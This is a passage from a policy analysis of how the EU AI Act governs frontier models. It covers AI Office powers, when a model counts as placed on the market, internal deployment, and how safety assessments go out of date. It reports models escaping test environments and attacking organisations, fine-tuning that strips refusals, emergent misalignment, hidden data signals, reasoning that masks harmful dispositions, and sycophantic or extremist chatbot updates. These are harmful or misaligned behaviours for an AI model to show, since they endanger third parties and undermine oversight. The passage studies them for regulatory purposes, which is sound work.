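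The drafters had good reasons to leave the criteria open. Tests for these risks become outdated within months, and a threshold fixed in 2025 might have measured something every model can do by now. Companies also know their models better than any regulator does. But they have an interest in releasing those models, and the company that sets the most lenient criteria gets to market first.

The AI Office does not approve the report. The company must submit it by the time the model is released. The company may take up to 15 business days longer if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it provides an interim report without delay. The interim report must give the reasons for releasing the model and any news about the wider risks, but need not include the full test results. If the AI company released its model on Monday 1 March 2027, the AI Office might have to wait until 22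 March for the evidence behind the conclusion, while customers were already using the model.

In the United States, Senator Adam Schiff's proposed MONITOR Act would require regulatory approval before an advanced model is released, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in Transformer, a publication on AI policy. In the EU, a model goes on the market unless the Commission intervenes. An understaffed regulator would therefore delay releases under Schiff's bill but let unexamined models through under the EU system.

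Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. It can do so only if the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, and there is initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act. To use this power before release, officials would need to learn of the problem before the report is due, for instance from the company's Framework, a whistleblower or conversations with the company.

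### The AI Office's powers

Three articles give the Commission increasingly intrusive powers, which it has been able to use since 2 August 2026.

The European Commission can demand documents and further information from a model's provider under *Article 91* of the AI Act. The request must state its purpose and a deadline, and the provider risks a fine if its answers are wrong, incomplete or misleading.

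It can also test the model itself. *Article 92*, on the Springlex site, requires it to consult the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, first. Under the implementing regulation, it can request as much access as the company's own employees have, including access to the source code and the model's parameters. It can also require the company to switch off logging so that the company cannot see what the evaluators try.

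Finally, under *Article 93*, on the RGPD site, the Commission can request that a provider reduce a risk or restrict, withdraw or recall its model. The article also lets the Commission request "appropriate measures to comply" with Articles 53 and 54, which apply to general-purpose models generally, but does not mention Article 55. Read literally, this means the Commission cannot use that clause to make a company redo a poor systemic risk assessment. It can request safeguards, but only after its own evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk.

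A negotiated solution is easier. Under the final part of *Article 93*, if a company offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk during a "structured dialogue", the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. If negotiation fails, the Commission can fine the company. The maximum fines given in WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) match those for providers of high-risk systems.

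### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, reports that companies with systemic-risk models received additional questions on Article 55. In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said these questions covered how companies prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access outside evaluators get, what companies do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. She said the Commission did not write to every provider because it had been in very close dialogue with some of them for months.

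Two incidents from the summer soon dominated the work. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic reported that its model Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. The AI Office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by the broadcaster Euronews.

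By November, the Commission was asking both companies for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says it asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. This matters for the Model Report because a company that can't follow what its model is doing will struggle to justify calling the model's risks acceptable.

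*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could follow in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. A case would be legally uncertain because the incidents happened during testing and the Act exempts research.

### Dialogue or verification

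Critics think the Commission relies too heavily on what companies tell it. In an open letter that Uuk also summarises, three civil society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell point out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to follow up its information requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market.

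The Commission has so far preferred to talk to companies first. Mätzler describes its supervision before August as "very cooperative", and Articles 91 and 93 both provide for a dialogue before a formal request. Companies are likely to share more about a half-finished model with an official who is not about to fine them, and early conversations are one of the few ways the AI Office can learn of a problem before release.

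The summer's incidents support the critics on one point, however. Voluntary disclosure did not give the AI Office enough information about two of the best-known AI companies, so it had to use its formal powers to request more. Those requests still produce only the companies' own statements. Somebody independent of the company has to run the test to find out whether a model completes 22 break-ins or 40.

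The AI Office has begun to prepare for that by appointing a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and by opening channels for whistleblowers and for complaints from companies that build on a model, such as the maker of the hiring tool. It can also hire outside experts, but it must take into account any contracts they have had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. That may limit its choice, because many people with the right skills have worked with the companies whose models they would be testing.

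How much testing the AI Office can do will depend on its staff. The Code's benchmark is 20 business days per test. At that rate, one team checking a single model for the four named risks in turn would need 80 business days, or about 16 weeks, and the company may have released the model's successor by then.

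## When a system counts as placed on the market

The Act ties the deadline for both assessments to an event called placing on the market. The software company must finish the conformity assessment of its hiring tool before this event, and the AI company must normally submit its Model Report by then. The event also determines which version the assessment describes. The software company can rewrite its prompts every day during development, because only a change made after the tool has gone on the market or into service can be a substantial modification. Any change after that point may call the assessment into question.

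It is usually easy to tell when a lift or a toy has been placed on the market. AI products reach people more gradually, and the developer's staff, a few favoured customers and a small share of the public may all be using a version months before its official launch.

### Three legal terms

The Act distinguishes three events. The definitions below paraphrase the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act.

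| Term | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Making available on the market | supplying a system or general-purpose model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, for payment or free of charge | a reseller supplies the hiring tool to a supermarket chain |
| Placing on the market | making a system or general-purpose model available on the EU market for the first time | the software company supplies the tool to the reseller |
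| Putting into service | supplying a system for its intended purpose, either directly to the deployer for first use or for the provider's own use in the EU | a supermarket chain builds its own hiring tool and starts ranking applicants with it |

Companies place a product on the market only once, even if they make it available many times. The rule on putting into service covers companies that build a high-risk system for their own use and never sell it. That rule applies only to systems, while a general-purpose model comes under the Act when its provider places it on the market, so it is hard to say what the law requires of a model that never leaves the company.

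### Research, testing and real applicants

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development from the Act until a system or model is placed on the market or put into service. Other EU law, such as data protection law, still applies. Recital 25 (artificialintelligenceact.eu) extends the exemption to product-oriented research, so the software company can use it while building a tool for sale.

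It does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which means temporarily testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. The software company may score 4,000 old CVs in its own office under the exemption. Once it ranks people who are applying for jobs now, it needs another legal basis. It could join a regulatory sandbox, a test programme that an authority supervises, or use the procedure in Article 60. Among other things, Article 60 requires a company to:

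- submit a testing plan to the market surveillance authority and obtain approval, which it can generally assume after 30 days without an answer
- register the test
- finish within six months, with one possible extension of another six
- obtain informed consent from the people affected, with an exception for some law enforcement tests
- ensure that people can reverse or disregard the system's output

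If the company meets all the conditions, the trial does not count as placing the tool on the market or putting it into service. If it breaks one, it loses this protection and may have supplied a high-risk system without an assessment.

Valid consent is difficult to obtain in hiring because it must be freely given, and an applicant who fears that refusing will cost them the job is hardly free. A wrong rejection is also hard to reverse once somebody else has the job. The safest trial would run the tool alongside the usual procedure and show recruiters its ranking only after they have decided.

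Article 60, on real-world testing, originally covered only the uses in Annex III. The 2026 amendment widened such testing from 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. A new *Article 60a* covers products that have their own approval systems, such as cars and aircraft. For now, makers of hiring tools have little reason to use Article 60 testing, because they can sell their tools without any assessment until December 2027.

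General-purpose models have no equivalent procedure. A company that wants to test an unreleased model with the public cannot get a plan approved and be guaranteed that the trial won't count as a release. It has to work out from the definitions whether the trial places the model on the market.

### Comparison sites, live tests and previews

An AI company that enters a new model on a public comparison site a month before launch has probably already placed it on the market. Visitors to these sites ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give nine examples of placing a model on the market. None mentions comparison sites, but one, a chatbot that people in the EU can use through a website, is very similar. The model can count even if visitors pay nothing,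 and a company that collects votes to improve a product is probably engaged in a commercial activity.

The company has two counterarguments, both weak. The first is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before they go on the market, but this exclusion ends once the company supplies the model for use. The second is that a provider is someone who supplies a model under its own name or trademark, while this model appears under a codename. If that argument worked, any company could postpone its duties by hiding its name. A cautious company would have its Model Report ready before the model appears on the site.

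Suppose the software company runs an A/B test inside its live product. The supermarket chain receives 40,000 applications a year, and the company sends 5% of them to a new ranking method to see whether it works better, so the new method ranks 2,000 real applicants. If the new method is a change to the existing tool, the company has to determine whether it is a substantial modification. If it is a separate system still in development, the company is testing it in real-world conditions and must follow Article 60 or use a regulatory sandbox. The research exemption does not apply in either case.

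For the AI company, whether a test places a new model on the market depends on how the new version was trained. Pre-training is the main training run that gives a model its general abilities, and the European Commission counts everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. If the company shows 5% of its chatbot users a newly fine-tuned version of its current model, that model is already on the market and the company's existing duties continue. If the version comes from a new pre-training run, it is a new model, and the company places it on the market when the first EU user in the test receives an answer.

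Private previews are easier to classify, whatever the company calls them. If the software company lends its tool free to one supermarket chain for three months and recruiters use it to fill vacancies, the company has supplied the tool to a deployer for first use. If the recruiters only try it on last year's vacancies, nobody's job depends on the result, and the company can reasonably call this testing.

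The same reasoning applies to a model that the AI company offers to a few vetted organisations. The definitions set no minimum number of customers, and the Commission's examples include copying a model onto a single customer's own computers. Vetting may reduce the risk, but it does not delay the duties. Offering the model only to customers outside the EU may not avoid the duties either. If a customer builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, the Commission considers the model placed on the EU market too. The AI company is then the model's provider, unless it has clearly ruled out distribution and use in the EU, in which case the product's maker becomes the provider.

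Giving outside safety evaluators access to a model should not count as a release, even though they too are a small, vetted group. They receive the model to test it, and signatories of the Code generally need their results before release. If this access counted as a release, companies could not complete the assessment in time.

### Models that only the developer's staff use

AI companies often use their best models themselves before anyone else can. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before its release. Researchers call this practice internal deployment, but the Act does not mention it by name.

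The European Commission considers a model placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. This guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Applied to an unreleased model, it might give these results:

| Internal use | Does the model count as placed on the market? |
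|---|---|
| Drafting summaries of technical meetings | probably not |
| Running the only fraud check on customers' payments | probably, because the service depends on it |
| Ranking applicants for the company's Paris office | yes, because it affects their rights |
| Writing code for the next model | disputed |

Matteo Pistillo works at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. He argues that most internal deployment falls under the Act, and his main argument has three steps:

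1. Staff rarely use a bare model. To be useful, it needs an interface, tools and permissions, which make it part of an AI system.
2. A company that supplies a system for its own use in the EU puts that system into service.
3. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.

He adds that any other reading would be odd, because the Act would then cover internal systems built on narrow models but not those built on the most capable ones.

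The third step is the weakest. Recital 97 also exempts a company's own model "in any case" when the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo quotes this exemption only in a footnote, but it seems to limit his argument to the internal uses that the Commission already includes. The second step also has a geographical limit. An American developer could give the model only to its staff in California and argue that nobody uses it in the EU. The Act covers foreign systems whose output people use in the EU, but this clause does not mention general-purpose models.

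The most important internal use is developing the next model. Companies might call this scientific research, since Article 2(6) exempts systems and models built and used only for that purpose. A model that the company also plans to sell cannot meet that condition. For models that stay inside the company, Pistillo borrows a distinction from EU chemicals law, where scientific research means controlled work with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research can extend to full-scale production. By analogy, a model that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour would count as scientific research, while one that makes the company's training runs more efficient would count as product development.

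The comparison has limits, as Pistillo acknowledges. CERN's particle accelerator is very large-scale science, and EU data protection law counts technological development and privately funded research as scientific. But the purpose of the work is still a useful test. A commercial developer will struggle to argue that a model which writes most of the code for its next product is a purely scientific instrument. The developer has a better chance of arguing that the model is useful but not "essential", because its engineers could write the code themselves, though this argument will weaken as they write less of it.

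### Incidents with unreleased models

The question became urgent in 2026, when models got out of several companies' test environments and into other organisations' computers. The Commission told the reporter Joana Soares that the duties on systemic risk apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). This fits the duty to notify the Commission of a large model before the model exists.

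But the duties apply to a model's provider, and a company becomes the provider by placing the model on the market. A company that later releases a model should have been assessing the risks all along, while one that abandons it after a disastrous test may never have become its provider. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not agreed on how far the AI Office's powers reach before a model's release.

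The gap affects incident reports most directly. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's best-known incident, in July, was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. Much could depend on chance under the Commission's definition of a model. If the version that escapes shares its pre-training run with a model already on sale, it is legally the same model, so the company is already its provider. If it comes from a new run, the duty to report is doubtful, even though the newer model is likely to be more capable and could do more damage.

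The Commission appears to interpret the duty broadly, though a court might interpret it more narrowly. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a required report on an earlier incident, in May, which also began in a test environment.

The type of harm also matters, because Article 3 defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. A model that breaks into a company's network and leaves without damaging anything might cause none of these. Signatories of the Code have also promised to report cyber incidents, but other companies have not.

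Even a report may reveal little. The EU does not require an independent investigation of incidents, as GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out, so the AI Office starts with the company's own account. The remedies are also designed for products on sale, and withdrawing a model from the market achieves nothing if it was never there. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a provider can also say it has shut down the model and now uses another one.

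### Whether the duties should start earlier

The case for starting duties earlier is that a model can cause harm before anyone sells it. It can escape during testing, someone can steal it, or the company can use it to build a successor that nobody outside the company has examined. California already requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use. Under the EU's rules, a company that uses its most dangerous model only internally may have fewer duties than one that sells a weaker model, which is hard to justify if the aim is to prevent large-scale harm.

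If the Act required a full assessment of models still in development, much of the burden would fall on researchers. Developers train many experimental models and discard most of them. A full assessment of one model can occupy a team for months, so requiring one for every experiment would stop a great deal of harmless work, including safety research on models designed to misbehave. Developers also cannot complete a full assessment before a model's first use, because they have to run the model to measure what it can do.

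Requiring an assessment when a model moves from research to staff use would avoid most of these drawbacks. OpenAI adopted such a rule in November 2026. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, it announced that a model must pass one review before moving from research to staff use and another before release. This suggests that a developer can assess a model before its own staff rely on it without subjecting every experiment to the same procedure. However, OpenAI decides what passes and can change the rule at any time. A legal duty at the same point would also bind its competitors and make the dispute about "essential" internal processes much less important.

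It would not have prevented the 2026 test incidents, which happened before that point. Containment rules would be more useful for such incidents than an earlier assessment. Pandit suggests that regulators clarify which safeguards they can require, possibly including limits on internet access until a company has fixed its safety problems. Such limits would make some tests less realistic, but they would apply at the stage when the models escaped.

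## How an assessment goes out of date

The test results in the hiring tool's technical file describe how version 1.0 behaved shortly before the sale. If the software company updates the tool every week, a year later someone has to judge whether those results still apply after 52 updates. The AI company faces the same problem with its Model Report, and so does anyone who relies on either document.

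### The argument from staleness

The argument for testing again after a change has four premises:

1. An evaluation is evidence about one version in one setting.
2. Versions and settings change after the evaluation.
3. The evidence carries over only if the change left the tested property intact.
4. Often nobody knows whether it did without testing again.

If all four are true, a provider can lose its evidence that a product is safe even if the product is as good as before, or better.

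One objection to the first premise is that testers usually want to learn about more than one version. The old results are surely some evidence about version 1.1 of the hiring tool, which shares nearly all its code with version 1.0. Authorities approve a type of car after testing a few examples, and an engineer can explain from the drawings why the next car will brake like the last one. But nobody has a comparable theory for language models, in which a little extra training can change answers on unrelated subjects.

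A provider could try to keep the second premise from applying by freezing its product. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found in *Silent Updates* that five of nine model providers document a way for customers to stay on a fixed version. This helps for a while, but suppliers retire old versions, and a frozen product keeps its known faults. The software company also can't stop the labour market from changing.

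The third premise is too strict, because a change can improve the tested property or worsen it by an amount that doesn't matter. In the first assessment, 83% of the hiring tool's shortlisted applicants were suitable, against a threshold of 80%, so the tool could lose three points and still pass. It passed the disability test by only half a point. An assessment result therefore holds as long as the system would still pass, and a pass by a wide margin lasts longer than a pass by a narrow one.

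One objection to the fourth premise is that engineers often know what a change will do. They don't need to test the system on 4,000 CVs to know that a new logo won't make the ranking less fair. This shows that not every change calls for a retest, but it doesn't help with changes whose effects nobody can work out in advance, and a change that looks harmless may be one of these. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an extreme case, in which researchers trained a model only on number sequences that a misaligned model had written. They removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666. A reviewer who read every line of the data would have found nothing wrong with it, but training on it could still pass on the misalignment.

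After the system changes, the provider needs either a new assessment result or a good reason to think the old one still holds.

### Five causes

Results go out of date in five ways, and different people are likely to notice them.

| Cause | Example | Who is likely to notice first |
|---|---|---|
| The model changes | the software company fine-tunes it on customers' past decisions, or a hosting company compresses it to save money | whoever made the change |
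| Its surroundings change | a new prompt, a new tool, less time to reason, a change in a system that feeds it data | whoever made the change, often another company |
| Users or data change | the supermarket chain starts recruiting managers with the tool | the deployer |
| Testing methods improve | evaluators get 22 break-ins out of a model that had managed 17 | evaluators |
| Safeguards weaken | attackers find a way around a filter, or recruiters stop checking the shortlist | attackers, or nobody |

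The last three can happen while the product stays the same, so a legal test based on changes to the system may miss them.

A change in the input data can make a system much less accurate even if the software stays the same. Suppose the hiring tool loses part of the work history in 2% of ordinary CVs and 20% of two-column CVs. If 5% of applicants use two columns, the tool makes this error in 2.9% of all CVs. If a popular CV website then switches to a two-column template and the share of two-column CVs rises to 30%, the error rate rises to 7.4%.

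AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with outside tools, can also change while they run, for instance by storing memories of earlier tasks. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

Better testing can also make an assessment out of date, by showing that the old result was wrong from the start. If a model completes 22 simulated break-ins once testers give it more time and better tools, it could always have done so. The provider relied in good faith on a figure that was too low.

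Safeguards can fail suddenly. If somebody publishes a reliable way around the AI company's filter, its model can again complete 22 break-ins instead of three. A company can also lose a safeguard by accident when it moves to a different host. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure service filters content by default, but OpenAI's own service for the same models does not.

Human oversight is a safeguard too, and it depends on what the overseers have learned. A recruiter who has used the tool for a year knows roughly when to distrust it, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) argue that this can happen even with updates that the Act permits without a new assessment. In their view, telling users about every update would not solve the problem, because people would stop reading the notices.

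### Fine-tuning and the loss of refusals

The best-studied reason an assessment goes out of date is fine-tuning. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and further training can undo those refusals even when it has nothing to do with safety.

According to a 2024 policy brief from Stanford HAI, an AI institute at Stanford University, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. They spent $0.20 on OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, and the model became more willing to answer requests for bomb-making instructions and malware code, although they had trained it on neither. In a second experiment, they weakened the safeguards with only 10 to 100 examples, none of which was explicitly harmful or flagged by moderation tools.

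Those two experiments were attacks. In a third, which matters more to an honest company, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned models on ordinary instruction data and found that this also weakened refusals, though less severely.

Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) later showed in *SafeTune* how much the effect varies. They gave four small open models one round of harmless extra training on different subjects, then measured the models' average refusal rate for harmful requests across seven benchmarks.

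| Training data | Smallest fall in refusal rate (percentage points) | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.0 | 5.6 |
| Programming | 0.3 | 64.5 |
| General instructions | 26.4 | 44.2 |
| Medicine (two models) | 15.7 | 23.8 |
| Law (two models) | 28.4 | 35.9 |

The models remained largely safe after the mathematics training. After the programming training, one model refused almost as often as before, while another went from refusing 78% of harmful requests to refusing 14%. A company could not have predicted its own result from the subject of the training data or from another model's result. The figures come from a company presenting its own repair tool, and each is based on a single training run. Small differences between them therefore mean little, but chance is unlikely to explain a fall of 64.5 points.

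The choice of test can matter as much as the training data. One of the medically trained models refused 80% of the requests in one benchmark and 22% in another. A provider that had run only the first would have reported that the model was fairly safe.

Seth and colleagues also describe a credit-risk assistant, which could be a high-risk system under the Act. They fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions, and its decisions improved. Its refusal rate for generally harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. But on prompts that invited it to break fair-lending rules, the refusal rate fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of answers that used traits such as sex or religion as a justification rose from 67% to 96%.

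They call this a collapse, which overstates the change in refusals. The original model already complied with more than nine in ten of these prompts, and the percentages are consistent with a set of only 24 prompts, which would mean that refusals fell from two to none. The rise in biased justifications is better evidence. The case also suggests that a company that retests a lending or hiring product only on general safety benchmarks can miss the harm that matters most under the law.

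Customer service data can have a similar effect. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, researchers fine-tuned open models on 5,000 real message pairs from a booking company's support desk. The share of harmful requests that the models firmly refused fell from 42.6% to single digits, and the damage was worst when the messages contained personal data.

### Models fine-tuned for medicine and law

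Released models are a fairer test of how fine-tuning affects safety than models trained for an experiment. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* examines 100 models, including widely used ones for medicine and law. Ordinary fine-tuning often produced large changes in safety, but in no consistent direction. Many models improved on some safety tests and got worse on others, so whether a regulator found one of them less safe after fine-tuning could depend on the test used.

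Results for medical models are also mixed. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares medical models with the general models they came from and finds no significant overall safety benefit from the medical training. One family, UltraMedical, became consistently safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe became less safe. UltraMedical's developers may know how to specialise a model without making it less safe, or they may have been lucky.

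*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) covers seven models, including Qwen3-8B before and after medical fine-tuning. The researchers used pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's demographic group, much like the hiring tool's disability test. The original model gave biased judgments in six of 40 pairs and the fine-tuned version in 13. With only 40 pairs, chance alone could plausibly explain the difference. A provider with this result would have reason to test more pairs, but could not yet say that its product had become more biased.

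### Emergent misalignment

A model with weaker refusals complies with more harmful requests. In 2025, researchers found that training on a narrow task can also make a model produce harmful output that nobody requested.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to give disturbing answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. On a set of selected questions, 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The rate was about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1.

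In their control experiments, training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it for a purpose such as teaching. They therefore suspect that the model picks up the apparent intention behind the answers as well as the flaws.

The effect does not occur in every fine-tuned model. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models with 240 prompts, compared with eight questions in the original study. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both training runs. They also point out that the original team picked the eight questions because the answers showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance, the misalignment rate was 6%.

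Schreiber and Goldstein also found that misalignment tended to appear late, after a model had mostly learned its task. In five of seven affected runs, stopping early avoided misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. Betley and colleagues had concluded from training runs on a different model that early stopping would not be reliable. Even if it is, a company has to retest the model at several points during training to know when to stop.

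*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) raises further doubts. Its experiments produced misalignment that a handful of good examples seemed to remove almost at once, but much of this effect depended on the length of the answers in the training data. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could again move back and forth between good and bad behaviour. Emergent misalignment is thus a real risk for some large models trained on bad data, but a poor guide to what usually happens when a company fine-tunes on good data.

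A change in testing method can also make an old result obsolete. When Betley and colleagues asked their questions in a format that resembled the programming tasks, misaligned answers became more common and appeared in some models that had seemed unaffected. A provider that had tested only in plain English would have underestimated how often a product that writes code gives misaligned answers.

### The same model with less time to think

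Many recent models can reason at length before they answer, and companies often shorten or switch off this reasoning to save time and money. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) shows how this can affect a safety result.

He fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful. He tested whether the model would take more resources or access than its task required. The table shows the change in the share of acceptable answers, in percentage points, compared with the same model trained only on correct advice.

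| Harmful share of the training data | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful data appeared unchanged. With reasoning off, the same model was 30 points worse, and it gave harmful answers to 42% of new medical questions instead of 2%. A few sentences of reasoning were enough to hide about four-fifths of the change. If a company tested this model with reasoning on and later turned reasoning off, its test result would be badly misleading, even though only a setting had changed.

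Kaplan tested only two small models, and few companies would knowingly train on data that is three-quarters harmful. Training on correct advice, which he also tested, is closer to normal practice. With reasoning on, this training left the model's answers about its own resources as good as before, and any drop in refusals could have been due to chance. With reasoning off, the trained model refused harmful requests 31 percentage points less often than the original.

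Kaplan also found a change that did little harm. He put 100 exchanges into the conversation in which the model appeared to have given harmful medical advice, then asked his usual questions. The model's behaviour hardly changed, and it gave no harmful medical advice. It left 55 of 790 questions unanswered because it reasoned until it ran out of room, which would be a fault in a product, but not the fault he was looking for.

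### Commercial models that change under the same name

The software company rents its language model, so the AI company can change the model without the software company doing anything. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) made this problem widely known by comparing the March and June versions of GPT-4. When asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, the March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. The share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

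Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become stupid. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. The March version nearly always answered that a number was prime and the June version nearly always answered that it was not, so neither was working out the answer. When Chen and colleagues later added numbers that were not prime, the drop in accuracy was smaller, from 84% to 51%. The programming score fell largely because the June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running.

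The study showed a change in behaviour, which can be enough to invalidate an assessment, although the critics were right that it did not show a loss of ability. Even if GPT-4 was as capable as before, a customer whose software ran its code directly would have found the software broken in June.

A more recent comparison, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), found an improvement. It used an AI to play a user sliding into delusional beliefs in 20-turn conversations with OpenAI's models. In August 2025, the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI offered to developers for testing ChatGPT's behaviour gave about ten times as many bad responses, such as flattery or encouraging a delusion, as good ones. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed for the version offered under the same name.

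The comparison uses 14 opening prompts, and the August results came from another benchmark project. But GPT-4o scored about the same in both months, which suggests that the test had not changed much. The name of the GPT-5 version ended in "latest", so OpenAI had not promised customers a fixed model. Even so, anyone relying on a test report from August would have misjudged the product in October.

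Customers who choose a fixed version are better protected, but not completely. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that a model changed between June and August even though the researchers had pinned its version. One measure of bias halved, while a closely related one stayed the same. How often the model reasoned before answering also changed, and customers had no setting to control the supplier's serving software.

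Outsiders have little chance of tracing such changes. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine providers let an outsider check that the model it serves is the one described in its safety evaluation. The name "deepseek-chat" referred to successive models over 19 months, with ten documented releases. Six of the nine also restrict benchmarking in their terms of service, either outright or through clauses against building competing products. One author did all the scoring and a second checked the evidence, so individual scores could be off by a point or two.

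It is technically possible to link a test to the product, though that link is missing here. The hosting company Replicate labels each version with a code computed from its contents, so a customer can later check that it is getting the same files. The software company could ask for something similar in the written agreement with its model supplier that Article 25 requires.

### Two updates that went wrong

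OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025, and users soon complained that the model flattered them and praised bad ideas. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained that the update had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including one that rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the part of the training that had limited flattery.

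When OpenAI tested the update, the automated evaluations looked good and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured flattery, and it went ahead. The user trial may even have been misleading, since people tend to enjoy being flattered. Retesting after a change is therefore not enough if the tests cover only what worried the company last time.

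In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI apologised on 12 July and blamed an update to software upstream of the chatbot, which it said was independent of the underlying language model. Old code had added instructions to Grok's prompt that told it, among other things, not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. As a result, Grok gave extremist replies to extremist posts.

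According to xAI, whose account outsiders cannot fully check, the faulty update was live for 16 hours before the company removed it. If this account is accurate, the update invalidated the assessment of the chatbot without affecting the validity of any test xAI had run on the model itself. A few lines of text were enough to do this, so the size of a change is a poor measure of its importance.

### The statistics of retesting

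If old results are so fragile, the obvious remedy is to test every release from scratch. For rare failures this is expensive.

Suppose the software company wants to show that its tool almost never mixes up two applicants' records. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%, which is about 3/n for large n. With 3,000 trials and no failures, the company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. That would still allow up to 40 mix-ups a year among the supermarket chain's 40,000 applications.

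Repeating these 3,000 trials for a release every week takes 52 × 3,000 = 156,000 trials a year. If a person needs one minute to check each result, checking for a single type of failure takes 2,600 hours a year, which is more than one full-time job.

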